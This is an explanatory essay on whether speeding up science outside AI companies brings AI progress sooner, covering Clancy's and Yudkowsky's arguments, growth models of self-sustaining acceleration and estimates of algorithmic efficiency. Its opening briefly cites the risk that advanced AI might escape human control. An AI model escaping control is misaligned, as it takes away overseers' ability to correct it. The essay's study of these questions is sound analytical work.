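# Does scientific research speed up AI progress?

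## The claim and the routes from science to AI

Economists, AI researchers and philanthropists disagree about whether speeding up scientific research in general would noticeably speed up progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They agree that science contributed to today's AI systems, which rest on mathematics, computer science, chip engineering and a large trained workforce. Many people expect advanced AI to be dangerous, because it might escape human control or give destructive abilities to people who would misuse them. If faster science brings that danger sooner, its funders should weigh the risk against the benefits.

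At least one funder faces this within its own budget. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, runs a $120 million fund to speed up technological progress and economic growth, with science among its subjects. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it also announces faster and larger grants on AI, partly because many experts now think transformative AI may be only a few years away.

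### Two opposing answers

Matt Clancy (2024), an economist who led that funder's innovation policy programme, asked in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* whether faster science does more good than harm. His report opens with a hypothetical philanthropist who pays for ways to make scientific institutions work better, such as randomised trials inside the government agencies that fund research. The grants make people healthier and richer, but they also bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons. Clancy built an economic model to weigh the benefits against that harm, and he left out AI risk. He explained in a footnote that the pace of AI depends on major labs that "operate outside the traditional academic ecosystem", while academics still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences. He also told 80,000 Hours, a charity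 that gives career advice, that AI is "not primarily driven by academic science".

That footnote matters a good deal. In the interview, Clancy imagined that better science brings an inexpensive genetic engineering technology in year nine instead of year ten, while an AI able to counter its misuse still arrives in year ten. The dangerous gap opens only because the AI's arrival date doesn't change. If better science also sped up AI, the gap would shrink, but AI's own dangers would arrive sooner. The forecasters whose estimates Clancy uses rated those dangers higher than the risks from engineered pathogens, as a reader pointed out in a comment on his summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*.

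Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tied AI much more tightly to the rest of the economy in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). FAI stands for "friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky pictured a race between those trying to build it and the rest of the field. He argued that safety work consists of insights that build on one another, so it needs many years and extra people help only a little, while ordinary AI work splits more easily among many people and gains more from computing power. Higher growth, which he wrote "speeds up time", supplies more people and computers but no additional years, so in his view it helps ordinary AI work more than safety work.

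In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Yudkowsky also addressed the objection that growth pays for good things. He granted that growth would put more money and talent into safety research, but said it would do the same for the rest of AI. Similarly, he argued that a general advance of science might bring forward ways of raising human intelligence but would also bring forward unfriendly AI. He asked whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to help growth, though he did not propose slowing it on purpose.

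Yudkowsky's post drew two kinds of objection. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply on the same forum, reverses the post's point about time. It argues that if growth lets each researcher get more done in a career, one person can do more of the work in sequence, which suits safety research. This objection concerns whether safety research can stay ahead of AI, and does not dispute the premise that growth speeds up AI. A commenter on the post did dispute that premise, arguing that economic growth is only a proxy for technological growth and that the two can diverge. In the commenter's example, a cold war between China and the United States would slow the economy while speeding up research with military uses. An argument about growth therefore does not automatically apply to science.

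A third position, between Clancy's and Yudkowsky's, is that AI advances mainly through scaling (using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods), but science outside AI still adds something measurable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds links of this sort into an economic model. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds further research. The paper is about what happens when AI automates research, but the same structure lets researchers treat the influence of science on AI as a quantity to estimate, which may be small.

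### Four things called science

Some of the disagreement goes away once people specify which science they mean. The word can mean research in every field, from crop genetics to linguistics, or academic research on machine learning. Some people mean the science behind chips and energy, which affects how much computing a data centre can do and what its electricity costs. Others include in-house research and development at the companies that build the leading AI models.

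AI companies' own research clearly speeds up AI progress, since the companies fund it for that purpose. The dispute is mainly about research in general, academic AI research, and the science behind chips and energy. From here on, "outside science" means all research done outside AI companies, in any field. Most of it is done in universities and public institutes.

Clancy is right about where the leading models come from. Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, the same amount that Google spent on a single lab, DeepMind. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found less collaboration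 between academics and companies than expected. But these findings don't show where the ideas come from. Engineers can read university papers they didn't co-write, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* traces the intellectual foundations of generative AI to universities.

The science behind chips doesn't fit Clancy's phrase well. Chipmakers and their suppliers do much of it in their own laboratories, outside both the academic ecosystem and the AI companies. Funding university science therefore supports only part of this research.

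### How to measure AI progress

Most attempts to measure AI progress start from computing power, or "compute". A model learns from data through training, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. With the same methods, more operations generally produce a more capable model, and better methods reduce the number needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles the efficiency. As a rough illustration, the paper says the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. A company can use such a gain to train an equally capable model with less compute or, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence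 explosion?* (2026) points out, to train a more capable system on the chips it already has.

Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with ten times the compute, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. The raw compute in turn depends on the budget and on hardware price-performance, the computing power that one dollar buys. This gives

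effective compute = training budget × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

Outside science can affect any of these factors. Even a real contribution can be hard to see if companies raise their budgets much faster than the other two factors grow.

Economists measure how strongly one quantity responds to another with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 percent rise in the input raises the output by about 2 percent. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of the steps in each chain from an input to an output, then add the products if several chains lead to the same output.

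Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent more outside science raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.2 percent and hardware price-performance by 0.1 percent. Effective compute rises in proportion to each, so its elasticity with respect to outside science is 0.3. Elasticities along a route multiply, so one weak step can make the whole effect small. If science strongly affects university AI research (0.5) but university AI research barely affects what companies do (0.02), the product is 0.01.

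The same arithmetic gives a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In the simpler models of Cunningham and colleagues, this begins when a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new algorithmic improvements by more than 1 percent, counting the help that better AI gives to AI research. After that, further outside science might matter little, though earlier outside science could still have influenced when the threshold was reached.

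### Five routes into AI

A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people or fields that didn't pay for it. Science outside AI could spill over into AI in five ways, some much more direct than others.

Companies can adopt ideas for algorithms from academic research. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. Academics proposed the theory, and it made industrial models more robust. This shows that the route exists, but robustness is not capability, and one example can't show how much later AI advances would arrive without such borrowing.

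Better hardware lets the same budget buy more compute. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours the example of video games, which seem harmless but created demand for cheap parallel chips that developers of large language models later needed. Players paid for those chips, not a research council, so this is a better example of an unforeseen consequence than of scientific research speeding up AI. A more direct example would be a result in materials science that lets manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip. One reason to take this route seriously is that diminishing returns to research have historically been much weaker in computing hardware than in other sectors, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the model by Davidson and colleagues.

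Scientific research can also contribute to AI by training people. For example, a public grant pays for a doctoral student in machine learning, and an AI company hires the graduate. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces how staff carried knowledge between leading organisations. It finds that the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model runs through OpenAI, which had drawn its own talent mainly from Google Brain, a research team at Google. The organisations in that network are mostly companies. Universities train people before their first job, and how much they add depends on whether faster science produces more such graduates or only more papers from the same number of people.

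Tools and data are a looser category. Clancy's example is the digitisation of the world's text. People put books and articles on the web and built forums, and the resulting text became training data for language models. The formula for effective compute does not include data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input to capability.

The longest route from science to AI goes through economic growth. A new drug keeps people at work for longer, the economy grows a little, customers and investors have more to spend, and some of that money buys chips for AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of loop in their model, where output can represent either a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. They note that the firm-level loop is already running, as better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. That loop doesn't depend on outside science. A new drug would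 have to act through the wider economy, where they expect the feedback to be slower.

Clancy's footnote and Yudkowsky's argument therefore conflict less directly than they seem to. The footnote is about academic institutions, so it mostly concerns ideas and people. Clancy's examples of surprising consequences, video games and digitised text, fall under hardware and data. Yudkowsky relied heavily on economic growth, which can speed up AI even if AI companies read no scientific papers.

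### The question as a counterfactual

In the interview, Clancy reckoned that if science ran 10 percent faster for ten years, the world would end up about a year ahead. To make the question precise, we can compare two imagined worlds that are alike today, except that one gets an extra year's worth of outside science, spread over the fields in the usual proportions. The science effect is how much sooner that world reaches a given AI capability, such as carrying out a month-long software project alone.

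The usual proportions are part of the question because the policies in dispute, such as better peer review and easier immigration for researchers, speed up all fields of science at once. Clancy argued that an immigration law will not sort researchers by whether their projects are safe.

His footnote implies an answer close to zero. If faster science sped up everything together, including AI, the answer would be near twelve months. The answer could also be negative if richer universities kept people whom AI companies would otherwise have hired.

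Converting a gain in effective compute into months requires knowing how fast effective compute is already growing. Suppose the extra year of science raises effective compute by 10 percent. Companies would have made that gain on their own in a little over three months if effective compute doubles every two years, or in about 25 days if it doubles every six months. The same scientific contribution therefore saves less time when effective compute is growing faster.

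The research lag is the time between a scientific result and its use in an AI system. Because of this lag, how much past science has sped up AI is a different question from how much extra research would speed it up now. If science had gone more slowly since 1950, AI today could well be many years behind where it is. But a funder can only change research from now on. If a typical result takes twenty years to reach an AI system and a capability is five years away, extra research will hardly change when that capability arrives, even if the results prove useful later.

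## Growth models that combine scaling with a science effect

Researchers can use growth economics to express the science effect in days. Those who model AI progress mostly start from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, then add computing power and the help that AI gives to AI research. Their models rarely include a separate variable for outside science. Adding one is fairly easy, but the result then depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

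### Research with diminishing returns

Jones explained the pace of invention by the amount of research under way and the level of technology already reached. Cunningham and colleagues apply his model to AI by treating algorithmic efficiency, A, as the technology and research labour, L, as the input. With ^ meaning "to the power of", the equation is

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a lab with four times as many researchers makes progress only twice as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples, the same researchers add twice as much efficiency each year, but to a total four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves.

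Returns diminish because people tend to find the easier ideas first and can find each one only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains in AI that can't be repeated. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and they have corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

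With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency growth slows. It stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, in which case efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research, and a return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

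### Letting AI do some of the research

Cunningham and colleagues then add two links. The capability of a model depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, and a more capable model helps researchers find the next improvements. Higher efficiency now has two opposite effects on later research: the remaining ideas are harder to find, but there is better AI to look for them. The strength of this second effect is the product of two elasticities, one for each step. AI progress becomes self-sustaining when

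(1 − β) + (elasticity of capability to efficiency × elasticity of improvements to capability) > 1

The product in brackets has to exceed β for progress to speed up once staff and compute stop growing. If β is 0.5, a product of 0.3 gives a total of 0.8, and progress gradually slows. A product of 0.6 gives a total of 1.1, and progress speeds up.

Full automation of research does not guarantee runaway growth. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns could still prevent one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. Research effort then equals compute multiplied by efficiency, and growth runs away only if the return to research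 exceeds 1.

AI's help can also weaken over time. Companies may run short of compute for experiments, or AI may remain poor at choosing research directions. Some improvements have a low ceiling. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already reach 50 percent efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. They expect such limits to produce spurts of growth. The feedback loop through company revenue speeds growth, but they leave it out of their calibration.

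### How close AI is to the threshold

For the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at about 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that models gain about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling, and assume the same gain for a doubling of efficiency. AI then passes the threshold if one more point on the index raises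 research effort by at least 15 percent.

Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort at about 15 percent per point. With a return of 1, doubling research effort is just enough to double efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI's current effect on productivity from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported a fourfold gain from its model Claude. They compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. The two models are 16 points apart on the index, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50 percent, so progress would slow without more staff or compute.

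This calculation could be off in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put AI further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. Under one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, which AI would already have passed. The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends heavily on one disputed growth rate.

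Tadepalli gets a result close to the threshold from a different model. He objects that the Jones model treats research as a single pool of labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model instead divides AI research into tasks that are all needed to some degree. He defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency as how much of that work a unit of compute produces. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the research, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

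In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. The return for each has to exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He does not regard this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from the past. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

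### Where outside science is in these models

Neither calibration has a variable for outside science. Tadepalli's version of the Jones equation includes a constant multiplier for anything that makes AI research more productive apart from research output and existing technology. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) includes a similar constant in a model where new ideas depend on capital, labour and earlier ideas. A larger stock of outside science would raise both constants.

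In the equations of Besiroglu and colleagues, the constant does not affect the long-run growth rate, which depends on population growth and the exponents. Raising the constant once makes technology permanently more advanced than it would have been, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. This fits the idea of a science effect measured in days. But outside science keeps growing, so analysts who hold the constant fixed will attribute the contribution of that growth to something else.

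Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both attribute all algorithmic progress to research inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency across the field by the growth of staff and compute at AI companies. A method invented at a university therefore raises measured efficiency, but its inventors are not counted as research input. Tadepalli also measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies.

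*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Its equation for software efficiency follows Jones. Research effort is the product of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and the rate at which a company can run experiments with its coders and compute. The model takes the growth of compute and human labour as inputs. It leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, and it counts only the company's own research effort.

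Davidson and colleagues come closest to including outside science, because they model a network of linked research sectors. In their simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. An economist could add outside science as another sector, with one elasticity for its effect on hardware research and another for its effect on algorithms.

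Outside science would affect the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only if AI also sped up outside science, because otherwise there is no feedback loop between them. Even without that loop, outside science could bring forward the date at which AI becomes useful enough for the other loops to become the main drivers of progress.

Outside science has a smaller role in models based purely on scaling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In this model, the length grows half as fast if compute grows half as fast. We would expect this if compute growth also drove progress in algorithms. If outside science supplied steady improvements independently of compute, halving compute growth would slow AI progress by less than half.

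### Adding science to the equation

The simplest way to include outside science is to give it its own term in the Jones equation:

yearly improvement in A = k × R^λ × S^θ × A^(1−β)

Here R is in-house research effort, S is the stock of outside science that AI companies can use, and k is a constant. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much outside science raises the productivity of in-house research. If θ is zero, science has no effect on algorithms. When growth is steady,

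growth of A = (λ × growth of R + θ × growth of S) / β

Suppose outside science accounts for a fifth of the growth in algorithmic efficiency and in-house research for the rest. The true return on in-house research is then four-fifths of what researchers calculate when they ignore science. In the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, this raises the threshold from 15 to 19 percent. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency drops from 1.07 to about 0.86, which is no longer enough for acceleration. So if science contributed much of the past progress, self-sustaining acceleration inside companies is less likely than the published figures suggest, unless AI speeds up outside science too.

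The equation can also be used to check how large the share could be. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fifth of its growth is 0.22 in natural logarithms. For science to account for that fifth while its usable stock grows by 5 percent a year, θ/β has to be about 4.5, meaning that 1 percent more science eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 4.5 percent. That would be a very strong response, given that the return to in-house research is only about 1. The share is more plausible if the relevant science grows much faster than science in general, as academic machine learning might. If it grew by 50 percent a year, θ/β would need to be only about 0.5.

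Multiplying the terms is an assumption, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds them instead in its model of two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research plus knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this spread closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. In Gan's calibration, the spread supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first and less as the gap narrows.

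We could model companies and universities in the same way, with companies' own research as one term and the university science they use as the other. If we multiply the terms, 1 percent more science has the same percentage effect on progress however much companies spend. If we add them, science accounts for a smaller share of progress as companies do more of their own research, so it could have mattered a lot in 2015 and very little now. Clancy's view that AI depends on a few major labs fits the additive version better.

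The value of a research result also depends on whether companies would have found it themselves. A new mathematical tool may make every later experiment more informative, an effect the S^θ term describes. A training trick that company researchers were about to discover is less valuable. In the Jones model, it raises A immediately but makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so the head start shrinks. If efficiency triples each year, a small head start halves in about eight months when β is 1 and about fifteen months when β is 0.5.

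### An illustrative example

The example below uses round numbers to show how the calculation works and does not estimate the size of the science effect. Suppose each year spending on training compute grows 3.2-fold, hardware price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 3.2 × 1.4 × 3, or about 13.4-fold. The first two factors make training compute grow about 4.5-fold, within the range of 4 to 5 that Cunningham and colleagues report for the years since 2010.

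The contributions can be added as natural logarithms, which are 1.16 for spending, 0.34 for hardware and 1.10 for algorithms, or 2.60 in total. If outside science supplies half of the hardware gain, a fifth of the algorithmic gain and none of the growth in spending, it contributes 0.17 + 0.22 = 0.39 of that total.

An extra year of outside science therefore adds 0.39 to the logarithm of effective compute, which raises effective compute by about 47 percent. Without the extra science, the logarithm grows by 2.60 a year, so the same gain would take 15 percent of a year. The extra science thus makes AI arrive about 55 days sooner.

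The result changes a lot with the assumed shares:

| Share of hardware gain from outside science | Share of algorithmic gain from outside science | AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5 days |
| 50% | 0% | 24 days |
| 25% | 10% | 27 days |
| 50% | 20% | 55 days |
| 50% | 50% | 101 days |
| 100% | 100% | 202 days |

Each ten percentage points of the algorithmic gain that come from outside science add about 15 days to the effect, and each ten points of the hardware gain add about 5. It would therefore be most useful to find out where algorithmic ideas come from. Even if outside science supplied every improvement in chips and algorithms, the effect would be less than seven months, because spending accounts for the rest of the growth. An effect near twelve months would require science to drive spending too, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth implies.

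The split between compute and algorithms matters less. Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. With that split, and the same total growth and shares for science, the example gives 57 days.

Spending growth has a larger effect. If companies held their training budgets constant, the same scientific contribution would save about 99 days, because they would take longer to make the gain without it. If faster in-house research raised the growth of algorithmic efficiency to tenfold a year while science still contributed 0.39, the extra year of science would save only 37 days.

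The hardware route can have a larger effect if compute drives nearly all AI progress. Suppose that algorithmic progress follows the growth of compute, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and that no algorithmic ideas come from outside. Cheaper chips then supply more compute directly and also speed up work on algorithms. If outside science provides half of the hardware gain, it brings AI forward by 41 days, compared with 24 in the table.

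The example treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable, but they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms add capability only if a company has enough compute to use them. A good idea from a university could then go unused until companies had the budget for enough compute, and more such ideas would not bring AI any sooner.

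The 55 days include only the direct contribution of science. If better AI also speeds up AI research, an early gain leads to further gains. If we use the 9 percent figure from Cunningham and colleagues and lower the return to in-house research to allow for science, the effect would grow over several years towards about 100 days. That is probably too high, since they think the productivity survey behind the 9 percent overstated the gains.

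### When results arrive too late

All these figures assume that AI companies can use the extra science immediately. If every result instead took five years to reach an AI system, an extra year of science done now would leave effective compute unchanged for five years and raise it by 47 percent after that. A capability due in seven years would arrive 55 days sooner, but the extra science would not affect one due in three years.

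In practice, a funder can only add extra science gradually. A policy that makes science run 10 percent faster adds a tenth of an extra year of science each year. If a capability is five years away and there is no lag, half an extra year of science accumulates in time, and the capability arrives about 27 days sooner. With a lag of three years, only the extra science from the first two years arrives in time, so the gain is about 11 days, and with a lag of five years or more there is no gain.

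Different kinds of research will have different lags. An AI company can try out a method from a machine learning paper soon after reading it, while a new material has to go through chip design and manufacturing. Suppose algorithmic ideas take one year and hardware results take ten. For a capability three years away, an extra year of science done now would contribute only its algorithmic part, about 31 days. Training people can also be slow. A student who starts a doctorate now may not graduate before that capability arrives. An average lag across all of science would hide these differences, and a funder needs to know how much of the useful research can reach AI companies in time.

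In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting model described earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, research done at the end of 2026 has about eighteen months to affect this milestone. Such forecasts are very uncertain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do almost everything people can, would not exist by 2050.

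A funder who is unsure about the date can multiply the effect by the chance that the capability arrives after the lag ends. If that chance is 40 percent, the expected effect in the example is about 22 days.

The lag argument is weaker for more powerful systems that come later, because more of today's science will have reached AI companies by then. But if effective compute is doubling every month at that point, the same 47 percent increase would bring the next capability forward by only about 17 days. AI could also shorten the lag, for example by searching old papers for methods that companies have overlooked, and some of today's research would then arrive in time.

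## How much past progress came from computing power and how much from ideas

The 55-day example assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so researchers infer it by comparing AI models of different ages. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Growth in training compute is less disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

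To separate the effects of computing power and ideas, researchers plot the scores of models that share the same methods against their training compute and draw a line through the points. A newer model that scores above the line for its compute had better methods or better data. Researchers work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same score, and divide that by the newer model's compute to get the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

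A cruder version doesn't use the line. The researcher picks a score, finds the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and measures how fast that amount of compute falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of this research, shows that the result can be badly wrong when there are few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Using only these two models would give a fivefold gain every month, or more than 240 million-fold a year.

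### One estimate from data to result

No single benchmark covers a long period, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one common scale. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100 percent for more capable models and falling towards 0 for less capable ones. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year.

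They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in little besides compute. They used three generations of Llama, Meta's family of models, with four models in each generation, and found an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year for the leading models, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

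The same numbers imply that capability would still have risen by about 0.3 of the 0.55 points a year if training compute had stayed constant, so better methods and data account for slightly more than half of the improvement. The equation predicts the remaining 0.25 if compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the measured trend.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k differs between model families. Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that compute explains less of the rise in capability, so methods and data have to explain more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assume that k stays the same over time, so that a better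 method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Later experiments showed that this assumption may be wrong.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the later work relied on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and a different group of co-authors that efficiency had grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a little under threefold a year. They assumed that all companies' methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, objected that some developers have better methods than others. If those developers also use the most compute, a statistical fit can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho later wrote in the Epoch AI survey that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

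More recent estimates based on different data are often close to the old figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The price of using AI has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks, finds that the price of a given score drops five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition between sellers and better hardware. After removing both effects, Tadepalli uses a rate equivalent to about 3.2-fold a year for the efficiency of running models, not training them.

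Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate is higher than most published ones because those largely miss post-training, the further training that turns a model of text into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. Companies publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

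The highest figure, about sixtyfold per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, looked at the models that had reached each of several capability levels with record-low compute, fitted a separate line for each level, and averaged the slopes using subjective weights. The result measures how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. Some of that fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model's training compute excludes the compute used for the large one, so distillation can look like a huge gain in efficiency without helping anyone build the first model at a new capability level.

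*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) mainly finds a difference between catching up and leading. It analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using training compute, release period and developer to explain each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. Methods available to everyone made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell fiftyfold.

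At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. They compared the best model in the first year of their data, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two, which alone could account for the whole improvement.

That result depends heavily on the two models at either end. If compute had grown at its usual fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 14-fold between them, and shared methods would have contributed more than 40 percent of the gain in effective compute. GPT-4.5 was also inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5, which was released after the data end, used less training compute. Yet it is far ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Compute probably mattered more at the frontier than below it, but a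 share of 80 to 90 percent looks too high as a general rule.

### Better data

Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of data from that of other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained small models with combinations of them. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the work on data was filtering. The 2019 collection held web pages that had earned enough votes on the forum Reddit, while the makers of the 2025 collection trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

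With the newest recipe and the newest data together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so combining gains measured separately can overstate progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a similarly low rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate may be too low for leading models. Some recipes help only in large models. Many of the most useful innovations made big training runs stable or affordable, and small-scale comparisons can't detect this benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

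If data explains most of the gain, part of the progress that researchers credit to ideas came from spending. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025. A university paper on filtering web pages could still speed up AI, but research done elsewhere has little to do with a company's decision to pay more experts to write training examples.

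### Ideas that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

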